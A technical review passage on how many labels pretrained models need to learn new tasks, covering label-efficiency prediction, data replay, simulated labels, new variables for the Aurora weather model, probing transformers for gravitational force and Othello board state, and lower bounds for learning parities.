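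Here a larger exponent goes with a closer task, the reverse of what Hernandez and colleagues found between text and code. An exponent above one means that pretraining multiplies the effective amount of data by more as labels are added, whereas in the Python experiments this multiple shrank. The multiple could grow if the models trained from scratch had nearly stopped improving, because they would then need much more data to match even a small gain. The exponent alone is therefore a poor measure of how far apart two tasks are. The two studies' results also differ on model size, since smaller pretrained models saved relatively more data on all six heart tasks.

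A task where pretraining saves more labels can also gain less in final accuracy. Li and colleagues compared the best fine-tuned model with the best one trained from scratch, using the full training sets. On one of the closely related diagnosis tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 0.969 and the one trained from scratch 0.962, on the same scale as for the dividing cells. For structural heart disease, the scores were 0.819 and 0.794. The gain was much larger for the patient's sex, 0.941 against 0.823, although sex is not a diagnosis. A close task may need few labels after pretraining and still gain little accuracy, because a model trained from scratch also does well once it has enough labels.

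Longpre and colleagues varied the distance between languages more systematically, using 38 languages. They trained models on two languages at once and measured how much each language helped or hindered the other. On a scale where zero means no effect and negative scores mean interference, pairs with a shared script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Languages from the same family also interfered less with each other, but sharing a script made a larger difference. This suggests that much of the benefit of similarity comes from shared words and word pieces.

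A developer can also reduce the distance by changing the pretraining data. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares four pretraining mixtures at twelve model sizes. The mixture enriched with physics beyond the Standard Model lowered the fine-tuning loss at every size, and lowered it more for larger models. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that, across several image tasks, the amount of pretraining data affected the final error most, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data. For document search, *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) estimates that using fine-tuning computation on a larger pretrained model is 1.46 times as effective as using it on more new data. A better pretrained model can therefore replace some labels when they are scarce.

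### Predicting how many labels a task will need

The number of labels needed varies greatly between tasks, even with one model and one kind of data. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 30 specialised text tasks, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The model improved on some tasks with just 50 labels, but on others it barely improved until it had many more, and then improved sharply. On most tasks, its performance levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 labels. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning did not predict which tasks would need many labels.

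Je and Raffel's method predicts the whole curve from 32 labels. It runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, selects the 10% on which the model is least confident, and has somebody label 32 of those. For each labelled example, it computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the weights. The task should need few labels if the gradients mostly agree, because learning one example then also helps with the others, and many if they conflict.

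The agreement between gradients, measured as the median cosine similarity over all pairs, gives an estimate of the area $s$ under the learning curve. The curve runs from 0 (accuracy before fine-tuning) to 1 (the best attainable), and its horizontal axis is the logarithm of the number of labels, scaled so that 5,000 labels is 1. The predicted curve is then

$$\hat f(x) = x^{(1-s)/s}$$

Reaching 90 percent of the possible improvement takes about 270 labels for a task with $s = 0.8$ and about 2,100 for a task with $s = 0.5$.

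Across the 30 tasks, the average error in $s$ was 0.086. An error of that size matters, because lowering $s$ from 0.8 to 0.714 raises the estimate from 270 labels to about 700. Using the estimate is still far better than labelling 5,000 examples as a precaution, and Je and Raffel report that the method typically saves hundreds of labels per task. The method has a narrower range than the 30 tasks might suggest, because all of them are questions about text for which human performance is known, and none involves a physical quantity that nobody can judge by reading.

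### Mixing the old data back in

Developers often include some of the original training data in fine-tuning, because training only on the new task can damage a model's existing abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that this *replay* can also improve performance on the new task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, including 4 million unique tokens of target text. They calculated how much more target text standard fine-tuning would have needed to match the performance with replay.

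They also tried combining pretraining and fine-tuning in one planned run, with a single learning-rate schedule and the best placement they found for the target text. The last column below multiplies the gain from the single schedule by the further gain from placement and replay:

| Target text | Replay during fine-tuning | One planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87 times | 13 times |
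| Mathematics | 1.49 times | 16 times |
| Code | 1.09 times | 15 times |

Replay helped least for code, the target most distant from the original data, which came from web pages filtered to exclude code. For all three targets, planning ahead saved far more data than replay did. Even with the best amount of replay, a developer who can only fine-tune a finished model needs about 7 to 14 times as much target text as one who planned for the target, and the gap is largest for code. Pendharkar's encoder was a more extreme case, since a few hundred labels during training preserved a bit that, without them, no linear probe could recover afterwards.

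Kotha and Liang suspect that a single schedule does better mostly because standard fine-tuning restarts the learning rate and discards the running averages that the training algorithm has built up. They ask developers to release versions of their models saved before the final reduction in learning rate. Someone who started from such a version might get part of the benefit without having planned for the target.

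In models with 8 billion parameters, replay also raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. The extra computation depends on the share of old data. If half of the fine-tuning steps use old data, training takes twice as many steps as it would without replay.

### Labels from simulation

A simulator can often produce the labels for physical quantities, which replaces human work with computation, but the simulation can take far longer than the training. Yang and colleagues took 30.4 hours to simulate 450 flows on a cluster with 160 processor cores, about 37 times as long as the 49.6 minutes they took to fine-tune on them. They estimate that a cluster eight times larger would make the samples eight times faster. Making the labels would still take more than four times as long as the training, and the total processor time would be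 the same.

Pretraining had the same imbalance on a larger scale. Simulating its 28,856 flows took four months on two machines, and the 30 hours for the new wings are about 1 percent of that. With the 450 new flows, the pretrained network reached an error 84 percent lower than that of a network trained on them from scratch. Yang and colleagues extrapolate that training from scratch would need on the order of 10,000 flows to match it, which would take about four weeks to simulate at the same rate. These savings are for new shapes, since the network had already learned to predict pressure and friction. A new physical quantity could need more simulations, although some quantities take no extra computing to obtain because the simulator calculates them anyway.

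Choosing simulations well reduces the number needed. When they could run only a few simulations, Yang and colleagues got better results from simulating one flow for each of many wings than several flows for each of a few. In chemistry and materials science, researchers train networks on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them, and they often use the network itself to select which calculations to run. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of this approach. An undirected search can require many calculations. One project used 6,300, each on more than 100 atoms, to cover eight crystal structures of aluminium.

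*Active learning* runs quantum-mechanical calculations only on arrangements for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In each round, the current model explores many arrangements using little compute. A few are selected based on the uncertainty of their predictions, and the model is trained on the quantum-mechanical results for those. Uncertainty is often measured by the disagreement among three to eight separately trained networks, which requires three to eight times as much training. With active learning, 814 calculations were enough to describe liquid water, several kinds of ice and the boundary between water and air.

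Chepkasov and colleagues report that active learning often cuts the number of calculations for a particular material by a factor of ten. They also warn that the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random sample. In several recent comparisons, disagreement between networks was only weakly related to their errors, and uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where new labels are most needed. The reduction is therefore least certain for arrangements unlike anything in the pretraining data.

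## Adding water and energy variables to a weather model

Lehmann and colleagues trained heads for five water variables, including soil moisture, and eight energy variables on the same frozen Aurora model. All the heads had the same design, so differences in accuracy come mainly from the variables themselves. For four of the water variables, they also fine-tuned all of Aurora.

### How the heads connect to Aurora

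Aurora's encoder divides the input maps into patches about 110 kilometres across at the equator, each covering 4 by 4 grid points, and converts every patch into vectors. A processor then passes information between patches and moves the weather forward by six hours. A decoder turns the processor's output back into maps. The new heads also take the processor's output as their input, so they predict each variable six hours ahead.

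The input covers temperature, humidity, two wind components and geopotential (which gives the height of a pressure level) at 13 levels of the atmosphere. It also includes four surface variables and fixed maps of terrain, soil type and land. Counting both input times, that makes 2,256 numbers per patch, while the processor's output has 4,096. If a variable is missing, lack of room is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

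Aurora uses linear decoders with about 16,000 weights each for its original surface variables. Lehmann and colleagues gave their heads three layers and about 300,000 weights because the frozen model could not adapt to the new variables. Each head works on one patch at a time, so the processor's output for that patch must already contain any information the head needs from other patches.

The labels cover May 2002 to June 2014, and the tests use 2020. Most of the labels come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The precipitation labels come from MSWEP, which also draws on rain gauges and satellites, because ERA5 has known errors in precipitation. For the fine-tuned version, the researchers gave each new variable its own linear encoder and decoder, then trained the whole network on the old and new variables together.

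### Accuracy and the physics behind it

The correlations below compare the predicted and true values across the points of each map, with 1 as a perfect score. The errors are average absolute errors:

| Variable | Correlation, frozen | Correlation, fine-tuned | Error, frozen | Error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.040 mm | 0.019 mm |
| Precipitation | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.32 mm | 0.22 mm |
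| Runoff | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.005 mm | 0.003 mm |
| Soil moisture | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.015 m | 0.001 m |

Potential evaporation is the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. It depends mostly on wind, air temperature and pressure. Aurora learned to forecast all three during pretraining, so the head only had to combine them.

Precipitation varies much more from place to place, but it too is closely related to what Aurora predicts. Heavy rain often falls where winds carry more water vapour into an area than out of it, and that flow is the product of wind and humidity. Rain also dries the air and releases heat, so representing it can help a model forecast humidity and temperature. The head forecast too little precipitation along the fronts of storms outside the tropics, and its largest tropical errors were in thunderstorm regions near the equator. Its maps also showed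 square blocks the size of Aurora's patches, because it could not easily assign different values to the 16 points within a patch. This problem was much smaller for smooth variables such as soil moisture.

The head was still useful for forecasting cyclone Alex, which struck southern France and northern Italy in October 2020. It predicted high average rainfall over western Europe up to six days ahead, although the local amounts it predicted were often too low. Lehmann and colleagues had trained the head only on six-hour forecasts. For longer ones, they fed Aurora's weather forecasts back into Aurora and applied the head at each step.

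The precipitation head's measured accuracy depends on the reference dataset. Against MSWEP, its correlation of 0.71 equals that of FuXi, a specialised forecasting network, and slightly exceeds the 0.68 of ECMWF's conventional forecasts. Against ERA5, the head scores 0.62 and FuXi 0.93. The MSWEP comparison favours the head, which was trained on that dataset, unlike FuXi. FuXi's score differs by 0.22 between the two datasets, more than the 0.15 gap between the frozen and fine-tuned versions of Aurora.

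Runoff depends on rain and on what happens when the rain reaches the ground. In the Ganges and Brahmaputra basin, the head predicted the peaks that follow heavy rain between June and October but underestimated their size. In the Ob basin in Siberia, much of the runoff between April and September is melted snow, which the head could not predict. Aurora's inputs include temperature, which indicates when snow is likely to melt, but not the amount of snow on the ground. The fine-tuned model learned to predict the snowmelt runoff, though its overall correlation for runoff was still only 0.56.

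Soil moisture has the highest correlation in the table, but also the largest relative gap in error between the two methods. Correlation is a weak test because soil moisture differs so much between places. A head could score well by learning which places are dry and which are wet, since Aurora's representation includes each patch's position. Changes over time are harder to predict. In the Ganges and Brahmaputra basin, the head's predictions followed the seasons but rose and fell faster than the true values. Lehmann and colleagues explain that the head predicts soil moisture from Aurora's representation of the weather, and weather changes faster than soil moisture does.

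The head failed on terrestrial water storage, which covers all water from the surface down to the groundwater. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that heads cannot learn variables with little connection to the atmosphere. Groundwater can take years to respond to rain, and pumping also changes it, so two weather maps six hours apart give little information about its level. The labels may have made the failure more visible. They were anomalies, or departures from a reference level, so knowing that one region is generally wetter than another is less useful.

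### Heat and sunlight

The eight energy variables include heat passing from the surface to the air, thermal radiation, and sunlight at the surface and at the top of the atmosphere. Lehmann and colleagues compared the heads with ACE2, a climate model trained to predict energy variables from the start. The forecasts ran for 16 days, starting on the first of each month of 2020. For heat and thermal radiation, the heads' errors were close to ACE2's at both short and long range. This is consistent with the physics, since thermal radiation depends strongly on temperature.

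The heads did worse than ACE2 on surface sunlight. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to its unfamiliar pattern, because half the globe is dark at any moment and none of Aurora's original variables has such a boundary. The boundary's location follows from the time and place, both of which Bodnar and colleagues built into Aurora's encoder, but forecasting temperature and wind may never have required Aurora to compute it precisely. Clouds add another difficulty, since Aurora has no cloud variable and a head has to infer them from humidity and other conditions.

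### What the extra inputs contributed

Unlike the heads, the fine-tuned model received each new variable as an input, at the current time and six hours earlier. This matters most for soil moisture, which changes very little in six hours. A model could get a low error by slightly adjusting the latest input, while learning almost nothing about soil. The fifteenfold difference in error is therefore poor evidence that a retrained model can predict soil moisture from the weather alone. Where the weather inputs do not determine a variable, retraining alone cannot remove the remaining error.

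The extra inputs could also have helped with runoff. Current runoff shows whether snow has started to melt, and current soil moisture indicates how much more rain the ground can absorb. These inputs might account for much of the advantage that Lehmann and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning in the Ob basin.

Potential evaporation is probably the fairest of the four comparisons. It changes a lot between day and night, so its current value is a less reliable guide to the next six hours. Fine-tuning still cut the error from 0.040 to 0.019 mm, which suggests that the new weights helped. Even here, measuring how much they helped would require a fine-tuned model without the extra inputs.

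In use, a head needs only the weather maps that Aurora already takes, whereas the fine-tuned model also needs a starting value for every new variable. An organisation without an up-to-date soil moisture map can therefore run the head but not the fine-tuned version as designed.

### Why tiny heads took half as long to train

Training the heads processed 0.34 samples per second, about twice the 0.16 for fine-tuning. Every sample still had to pass through the frozen model, but that is normally only about a third of the computation in training, so the heads should train about three times as fast. Data loading may explain some of the shortfall, because freezing Aurora doesn't make its input maps smaller. Bodnar and colleagues report that when they trained Aurora, loading the weather maps usually took longer than the model's own computation, so smaller models were not always faster to train.

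Caching the activations could save much more, because Aurora would have to process each of the 17,000 samples only once, rather than in all ten training passes. If a head reads 1,024 numbers per patch, as Aurora's own surface decoders do, the cached activations would take about 2.3 terabytes at half precision.

The heads also used less memory, 65 gigabytes at peak compared with 99 for fine-tuning. Many processors have 80 gigabytes, so this difference can determine whether a small laboratory can do the work. However, Microsoft's *Fine-Tuning*, a guide for Aurora's users, describes memory-saving settings that let an 80-gigabyte processor calculate the weight updates for the full model.

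Both methods took little computation compared with pretraining. Ten rounds of 17,000 samples make 170,000 passes through Aurora, or 3.5 percent of the 4.8 million in pretraining. The reported speeds are probably per processor, because Aurora's pretraining ran at a similar speed per processor. If so, pretraining took roughly 13,400 processor-hours, while the heads took about 140 (1 percent of that) and fine-tuning about 300 (2 percent). The true shares of computation are somewhat higher because Lehmann and colleagues used newer, faster processors.

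The amount of computation was also about the same however remote the variable was. A head for groundwater has as many weights as one for evaporation, and a pass through Aurora takes as long for either. In these experiments, more remote variables had larger errors but did not take longer to train. Reducing those errors would require changes such as adding new inputs or adjusting Aurora's weights, rather than training the same head for longer.

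### Later extensions of weather models

Most of Lehmann and colleagues' variables were easy to express as ordinary maps, but other variables can require changes to the model's format as well as more training. When Bodnar and colleagues added ocean waves to Aurora, the new variables did not exist over land or sea ice, so they gave each one a second map marking where it was present. They also represented wave directions by their sines and cosines, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. Halfway through the period covered by the labels, ECMWF changed the system that produced them, so the team trained for 14,000 steps on the full record and another 10,000 on the later part alone. The resulting model matched or beat ECMWF's own wave model on 86 percent of the comparisons.

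Microsoft's July 2026 announcement, *Aurora 1.5*, describes a much larger extension that added 22 variables, including precipitation, cloud cover and solar radiation, and reduced the time step from six hours to one. Microsoft fine-tuned the original Aurora in stages, first adding the variables and hourly steps, then introducing random variation inside the model so that it could produce a range of possible forecasts. To keep long forecasts stable, Microsoft then trained the model on its own successive forecasts, using ECMWF data from 2018 to 2023.

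Microsoft's *Aurora-1.5*, the catalogue page for the model, describes the 22 additions as output variables. If none of them is also an input, Aurora 1.5 comes closer than Lehmann and colleagues' fine-tuned model to testing what new weights can do alone. Aurora 1.5 beat ECMWF's set of conventional forecasts on 88.9 percent of targets, but most of those targets were variables that the original Aurora already predicted, such as temperature and humidity at different heights, so the result is weak evidence about the additions. The announcement gives no training cost.

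The additions apparently didn't harm the model's original abilities, since the median forecast of Aurora 1.5's set had errors about a third lower than the original Aurora's in predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. Adding inputs takes more care because, according to Microsoft's guide, the weights that read a new input start at random values by default, which immediately disturbs the existing forecasts. Starting them at zero avoids this, as it does in LoRA. The guide also suggests training the new weights about three times as fast as the old ones.

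European weather services have tried an approach that takes less compute, in which they leave the model frozen and add a second decoder. In *Extending Aila variable selection*, Partio, Hieta and colleagues (2026) point out that learned weather models forecast the core variables well, but forecasters also need derived ones such as wind gusts, visibility and precipitation type. They added gusts to Bris, a high-resolution model for the Nordic region. They gave the new decoder the same structure as the original and trained it on gust maps for 2020 to 2024, which combine a conventional weather model with corrections from observations.

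At about 30 Finnish weather stations, the gust forecasts were slightly worse than those of the operational system for the first 66 hours and better after that. The operational system applies statistical corrections only for those 66 hours, which may partly explain the later advantage. Before the storm Hannes in December 2025, the new decoder predicted a raised chance of gusts above 20 metres per second three to four days ahead. The signal for gusts above 25 metres per second appeared later and stayed weak, although gusts at one station peaked at 27.9. Gusts should be among the easier variables to add, since they are closely related to the winds that Bris already predicts.

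A second decoder can also receive information that the frozen model never had. In *Fine-Tuning AI Foundation Models for Subseasonal Weather Forecasting*, Krikoryan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attach a second decoder to ECMWF's AIFS to predict large-scale weather patterns over Europe several weeks ahead. They propose giving it data on the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical rain that influences European weather. The same design would allow a fairer test of soil moisture in Aurora, because a decoder that received the current soil moisture could show how much of the fine-tuned model's advantage came from that input.

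## Variables the inputs determine but the model does not compute

Aurora's heads failed on groundwater because the weather maps contain too little information about it. A pretrained model can also fail on variables that its inputs fully determine, even when the calculation takes only a few steps. Gravity is the best-studied example. The force on a planet points at its star and weakens with the square of the distance, so the positions of the two bodies determine its direction and how its strength changes along the orbit.

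### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months, and divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn the coordinates into tokens. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on these 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

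They then fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet of our own solar system, with labels for 1 percent of the positions in each sequence, or at most ten per planet. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. If $(x, y)$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $r$ is its distance, all that remains to learn is

$$\mathbf{F} \propto -\frac{(x, y)}{r^3}$$

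At the other positions on the same orbits, the model still predicted the forces badly.

A larger experiment used about 10,000 simulated star-planet pairs, with only the size of the force as the target. Vafa and colleagues applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$.

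For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, relative positions and velocities to a very simple learner, which predicts from the two labelled cases most similar to the new one. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law in all five samples. The test was fairly easy because they had chosen test points close to labelled ones, but they gave the transformer the same points and labels.

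A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so positions alone reveal little about it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit, after which only the distance varies. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move visibly. The formula was still wrong ($m_1/e^{r}$), so hidden masses are probably not the main explanation. A wrong formula shows that the predictions depart from Newton's law, but not by how much.

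A model that has learned the law may also fail to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models from 2025 a list of 450 positions and the force at ten of them, described only as an "outcome". Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, although the models' training data certainly covered gravity. Much stronger models have since appeared, so this result may no longer hold.

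### Changing the training to expose the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins until training changes them. In Vafa and colleagues' finished model, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly compute an inverse-square force.

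Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it predicted less well, probably because small errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to correct such errors. In their simplified problem, with one star of fixed mass, the numerical version then beat the tokenised one at every amount of data they tried.

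Even so, how well a linear probe could read the force depended on how many past positions the model could see. These are the best $R^2$ values from any layer:

| Visible positions | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model could work out the ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. With two, it had to do something closer to Newton's calculation. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

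$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A probe that can read the last two positions and the predicted one can get the acceleration by adding and subtracting. The long-context model also has enough information to determine the force, because the force depends on the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Either description could serve as a belief state, but a linear probe reads the force much better from the positions than from the ellipse. However, the models that saw more positions predicted the orbits more accurately, even though the force was harder to read from them.

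The same equation suggests why computing the force would have helped Vafa and colleagues' model little. Their bins were about 0.014 times as wide as the distance from the earth to the sun. In a week, gravity pulls the earth away from a straight line by about one bin, and it pulls Jupiter away by about a twenty-seventh of a bin. Three successive tokens are therefore a very poor guide to the acceleration, and fitting a long stretch of orbit predicts the next token better.

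Liu and colleagues did not test whether their models could learn the force from a few labels. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did so with tokenised models pretrained in different ways. Each then received 25 force labels per orbit and 1,000 updates to all its weights. The score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the true force, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a right angle, averaged over 16 cases (eight planets, each at two time intervals):

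| Pretraining | Direction score |
|---|---|
| Next position only | 0.34 |
| With force labels | 0.28 |
| With angular momentum labels | 0.36 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.37 |
| Relative positions and a temporal objective | 0.54 |

The temporal objective trains the network to predict how its own representation of a planet changes as the planet moves. It brought the largest improvement without using any force labels. Force labels in pretraining did not help the model relearn the force later with a new head. This is surprising because early labels helped in experiments by Pendharkar and by Kotha and Liang.

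These scores are not very reliable, because they come from one pretraining run per method, vary widely between orbits, and were measured on stars about a hundred times heavier than any in pretraining. The model that scored best on direction also had a larger pooled error in the force vectors than the plain model (0.66 against 0.45, where always predicting zero scores 1). With five runs per method, angular momentum labels cut the average error in forecasting orbits from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units but left the direction score at 0.29, so a model can get much better at predicting orbits without getting any better at learning forces.

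With the weights frozen, linear probes barely predicted acceleration. On the four models Christou and colleagues tested this way, including the one that later scored 0.54, the probes' squared error was about 99 percent of the error from always predicting zero. The improvements also required changes to pretraining, so a designer who already has a finished model would have to repeat pretraining.

### Testing many variables at once

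Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues therefore propose a more general test, which asks whether a model relies on the state at all when it learns something new. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state behind an input $x$. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled inputs, and record its answers on new ones. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two measures are

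$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. IB stands for "inductive bias", R for respecting state, and D for distinguishing it. A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so neither measure means much alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

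They applied the test to Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs that they trap. The models saw only lists of moves, and different lists can lead to the same board. After pretraining on 20 million games, each of the five networks picked a legal next move more than 99 percent of the time. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read a sequence one step at a time, and the two Mamba networks are more recent relatives of them. The table splits D-IB according to whether two different boards allow the same legal moves. The last column gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on a new task, deciding which colour has more discs:

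| Network | R-IB | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves | Majority task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Every network was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Pretraining had rewarded the models for tracking which moves were legal, and they apparently relied on that in new tasks. For the transformer, pretraining left R-IB unchanged and lowered the overall D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62, so the pretrained version confused different boards more often than one starting from random weights.

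More labels did not fix this. With 500 labels instead of 100, the transformer separated different boards better (D-IB rose to 0.85) but also gave different answers more often for the same board (R-IB fell to 0.58).

Random labels are a severe test, however, because even a model that represented every square of the board perfectly would tend to give similar answers for two boards that differ by one disc, which lowers D-IB. More natural board quantities were much easier to learn. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on the majority task from 75 to 96 percent. It also helped the transformer decide whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black holds more of the edge.

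Vafa and colleagues report that the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) correlates with success on these three tasks, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97, and conclude that models with a better inductive bias transfer better. But they omit the coefficients' signs. When calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, the coefficients for accuracy are almost the same size but negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which treats nearly all boards differently and so has a ratio of about 23, several times that of any other network. R-IB alone does correlate with accuracy in the expected direction, at 0.53 to 0.77, which is some evidence that treating equal boards alike helps with new tasks, although the published ratio does not support this.

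### Why a probe can read the board anyway

Earlier researchers concluded that a transformer trained on Othello moves represents the board. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they trained one small nonlinear probe per square to classify it as black, white or empty. The probes' error rate was 1.7 percent on the trained network and 26.2 percent on one with random weights. Linear probes did hardly better than guessing, but they worked well when later researchers labelled discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of by colour.

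The reason is that colour combines two facts. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. This is an *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. No weighted sum can compute it. For any weighted sum $f$ of two bits plus a constant,

$$f(1,0) + f(0,1) = f(0,0) + f(1,1)$$

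so $f$ cannot be high for both inputs on the left and low for both on the right. The ownership of a disc is therefore linearly readable, but its colour needs a nonlinear head, although the two differ only by whose turn it is.

These scores are good evidence that the network learned the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends judging a probe's score between a floor, which simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, which the full input allows. The random network's 73.8 percent can serve as a rough floor, and the ceiling is 100 percent because the moves determine the board. On that scale, the trained network's 98.3 percent covers 94 percent of the gap. The network also uses what the probes find, since overwriting the activations along the probes' directions changes the moves it predicts, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts.

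The probes can succeed even when the model fails Vafa and colleagues' test, because the two measure different things. A probe's trainer chooses the target in advance and can generate as many labels as she likes from the rules of the game. In Vafa and colleagues' test, the model has 100 labels and 768 activations per layer, so many weightings of the activations fit all the labels exactly. Which one training finds depends on which directions in the activations are strong, as in Canatar and colleagues' theory. If the legal moves lie in strong directions and the rest of the board in weak ones, the model will mostly learn from the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues make the related point that a probe does not show which of several readable descriptions a model will use.

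This suggests a way to add a new board quantity with fewer labels of that quantity. A designer can first train probes for the 64 squares, where labels are plentiful, then use the scarce labels of the new quantity to train a predictor on the probes' outputs instead of the raw activations. The simple learner that recovered Newton's law had the same advantage, because it was given the true state as input.

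### When the search is the main cost

Black or white takes one XOR. The search becomes much harder when the target combines many bits and nobody knows which. Suppose that each input is a string of 100 random bits, and that the label says whether the number of ones in $k$ hidden positions is odd. This *parity* is the same kind of target as in Whitney and colleagues' example. Once the positions are known, computing it takes $k - 1$ XORs. Finding them is another matter:

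| Hidden positions | Possible sets | Labels that identify the set | Queries needed at precision 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | about 18 | 16 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | about 44 | 1.7 billion |

The labels go a long way because each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. Identifying the right set with so few would normally require checking a vast number of candidates, but about 100 labels allow a shortcut called *Gaussian elimination*. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each label is then an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose that input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0. The equations are

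$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$$

Adding the first equation to the third gives $s_3 = 1$. The second equation then gives $s_2 = 0$ and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the hidden positions are 1 and 3. For 100 bits, the method takes roughly a million elementary operations, whatever $k$ is.

Neural networks do not normally learn this way. They follow gradients, which are averages over examples, and these averages contain almost no information about a parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. A guess with nine of ten positions right therefore matches the labels half the time, no better than a guess with none right.

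One can turn this into a lower bound that depends on no unproved assumption. In the *statistical query* model, a learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function $q(x, y)$ with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all examples to within a tolerance $\tau$. Write the label as $y = \chi_S(x)$, which is 1 or −1 depending on the parity of the bits in the hidden set $S$. Since $y$ has only two values, every query has the form $q_0(x) + y\,q_1(x)$, and its average is

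$$\mathbb{E}[q_0(x)] + \mathbb{E}[q_1(x)\,\chi_S(x)]$$

Only the second term depends on $S$. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of this term sum to at most 1 over all possible sets, so its absolute value can exceed $\tau$ for at most $1/\tau^2$ sets. For all the others, $\mathbb{E}[q_0(x)]$ is an acceptable answer, so the learner cannot distinguish them. One query at precision 0.01 eliminates at most 10,000 sets, which gives the last column of the table.

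Using less precise queries doesn't avoid this work. An average accurate to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, so if each query uses fresh examples, the learner has to process roughly one example per possible set. For ten hidden positions, this is 17 trillion examples, compared with 100 for Gaussian elimination. The bound applies to gradient descent on any architecture if the gradients contain a constant amount of noise. Each weight's gradient is in effect one query, so a larger network can make more queries per step but still needs as many in total.

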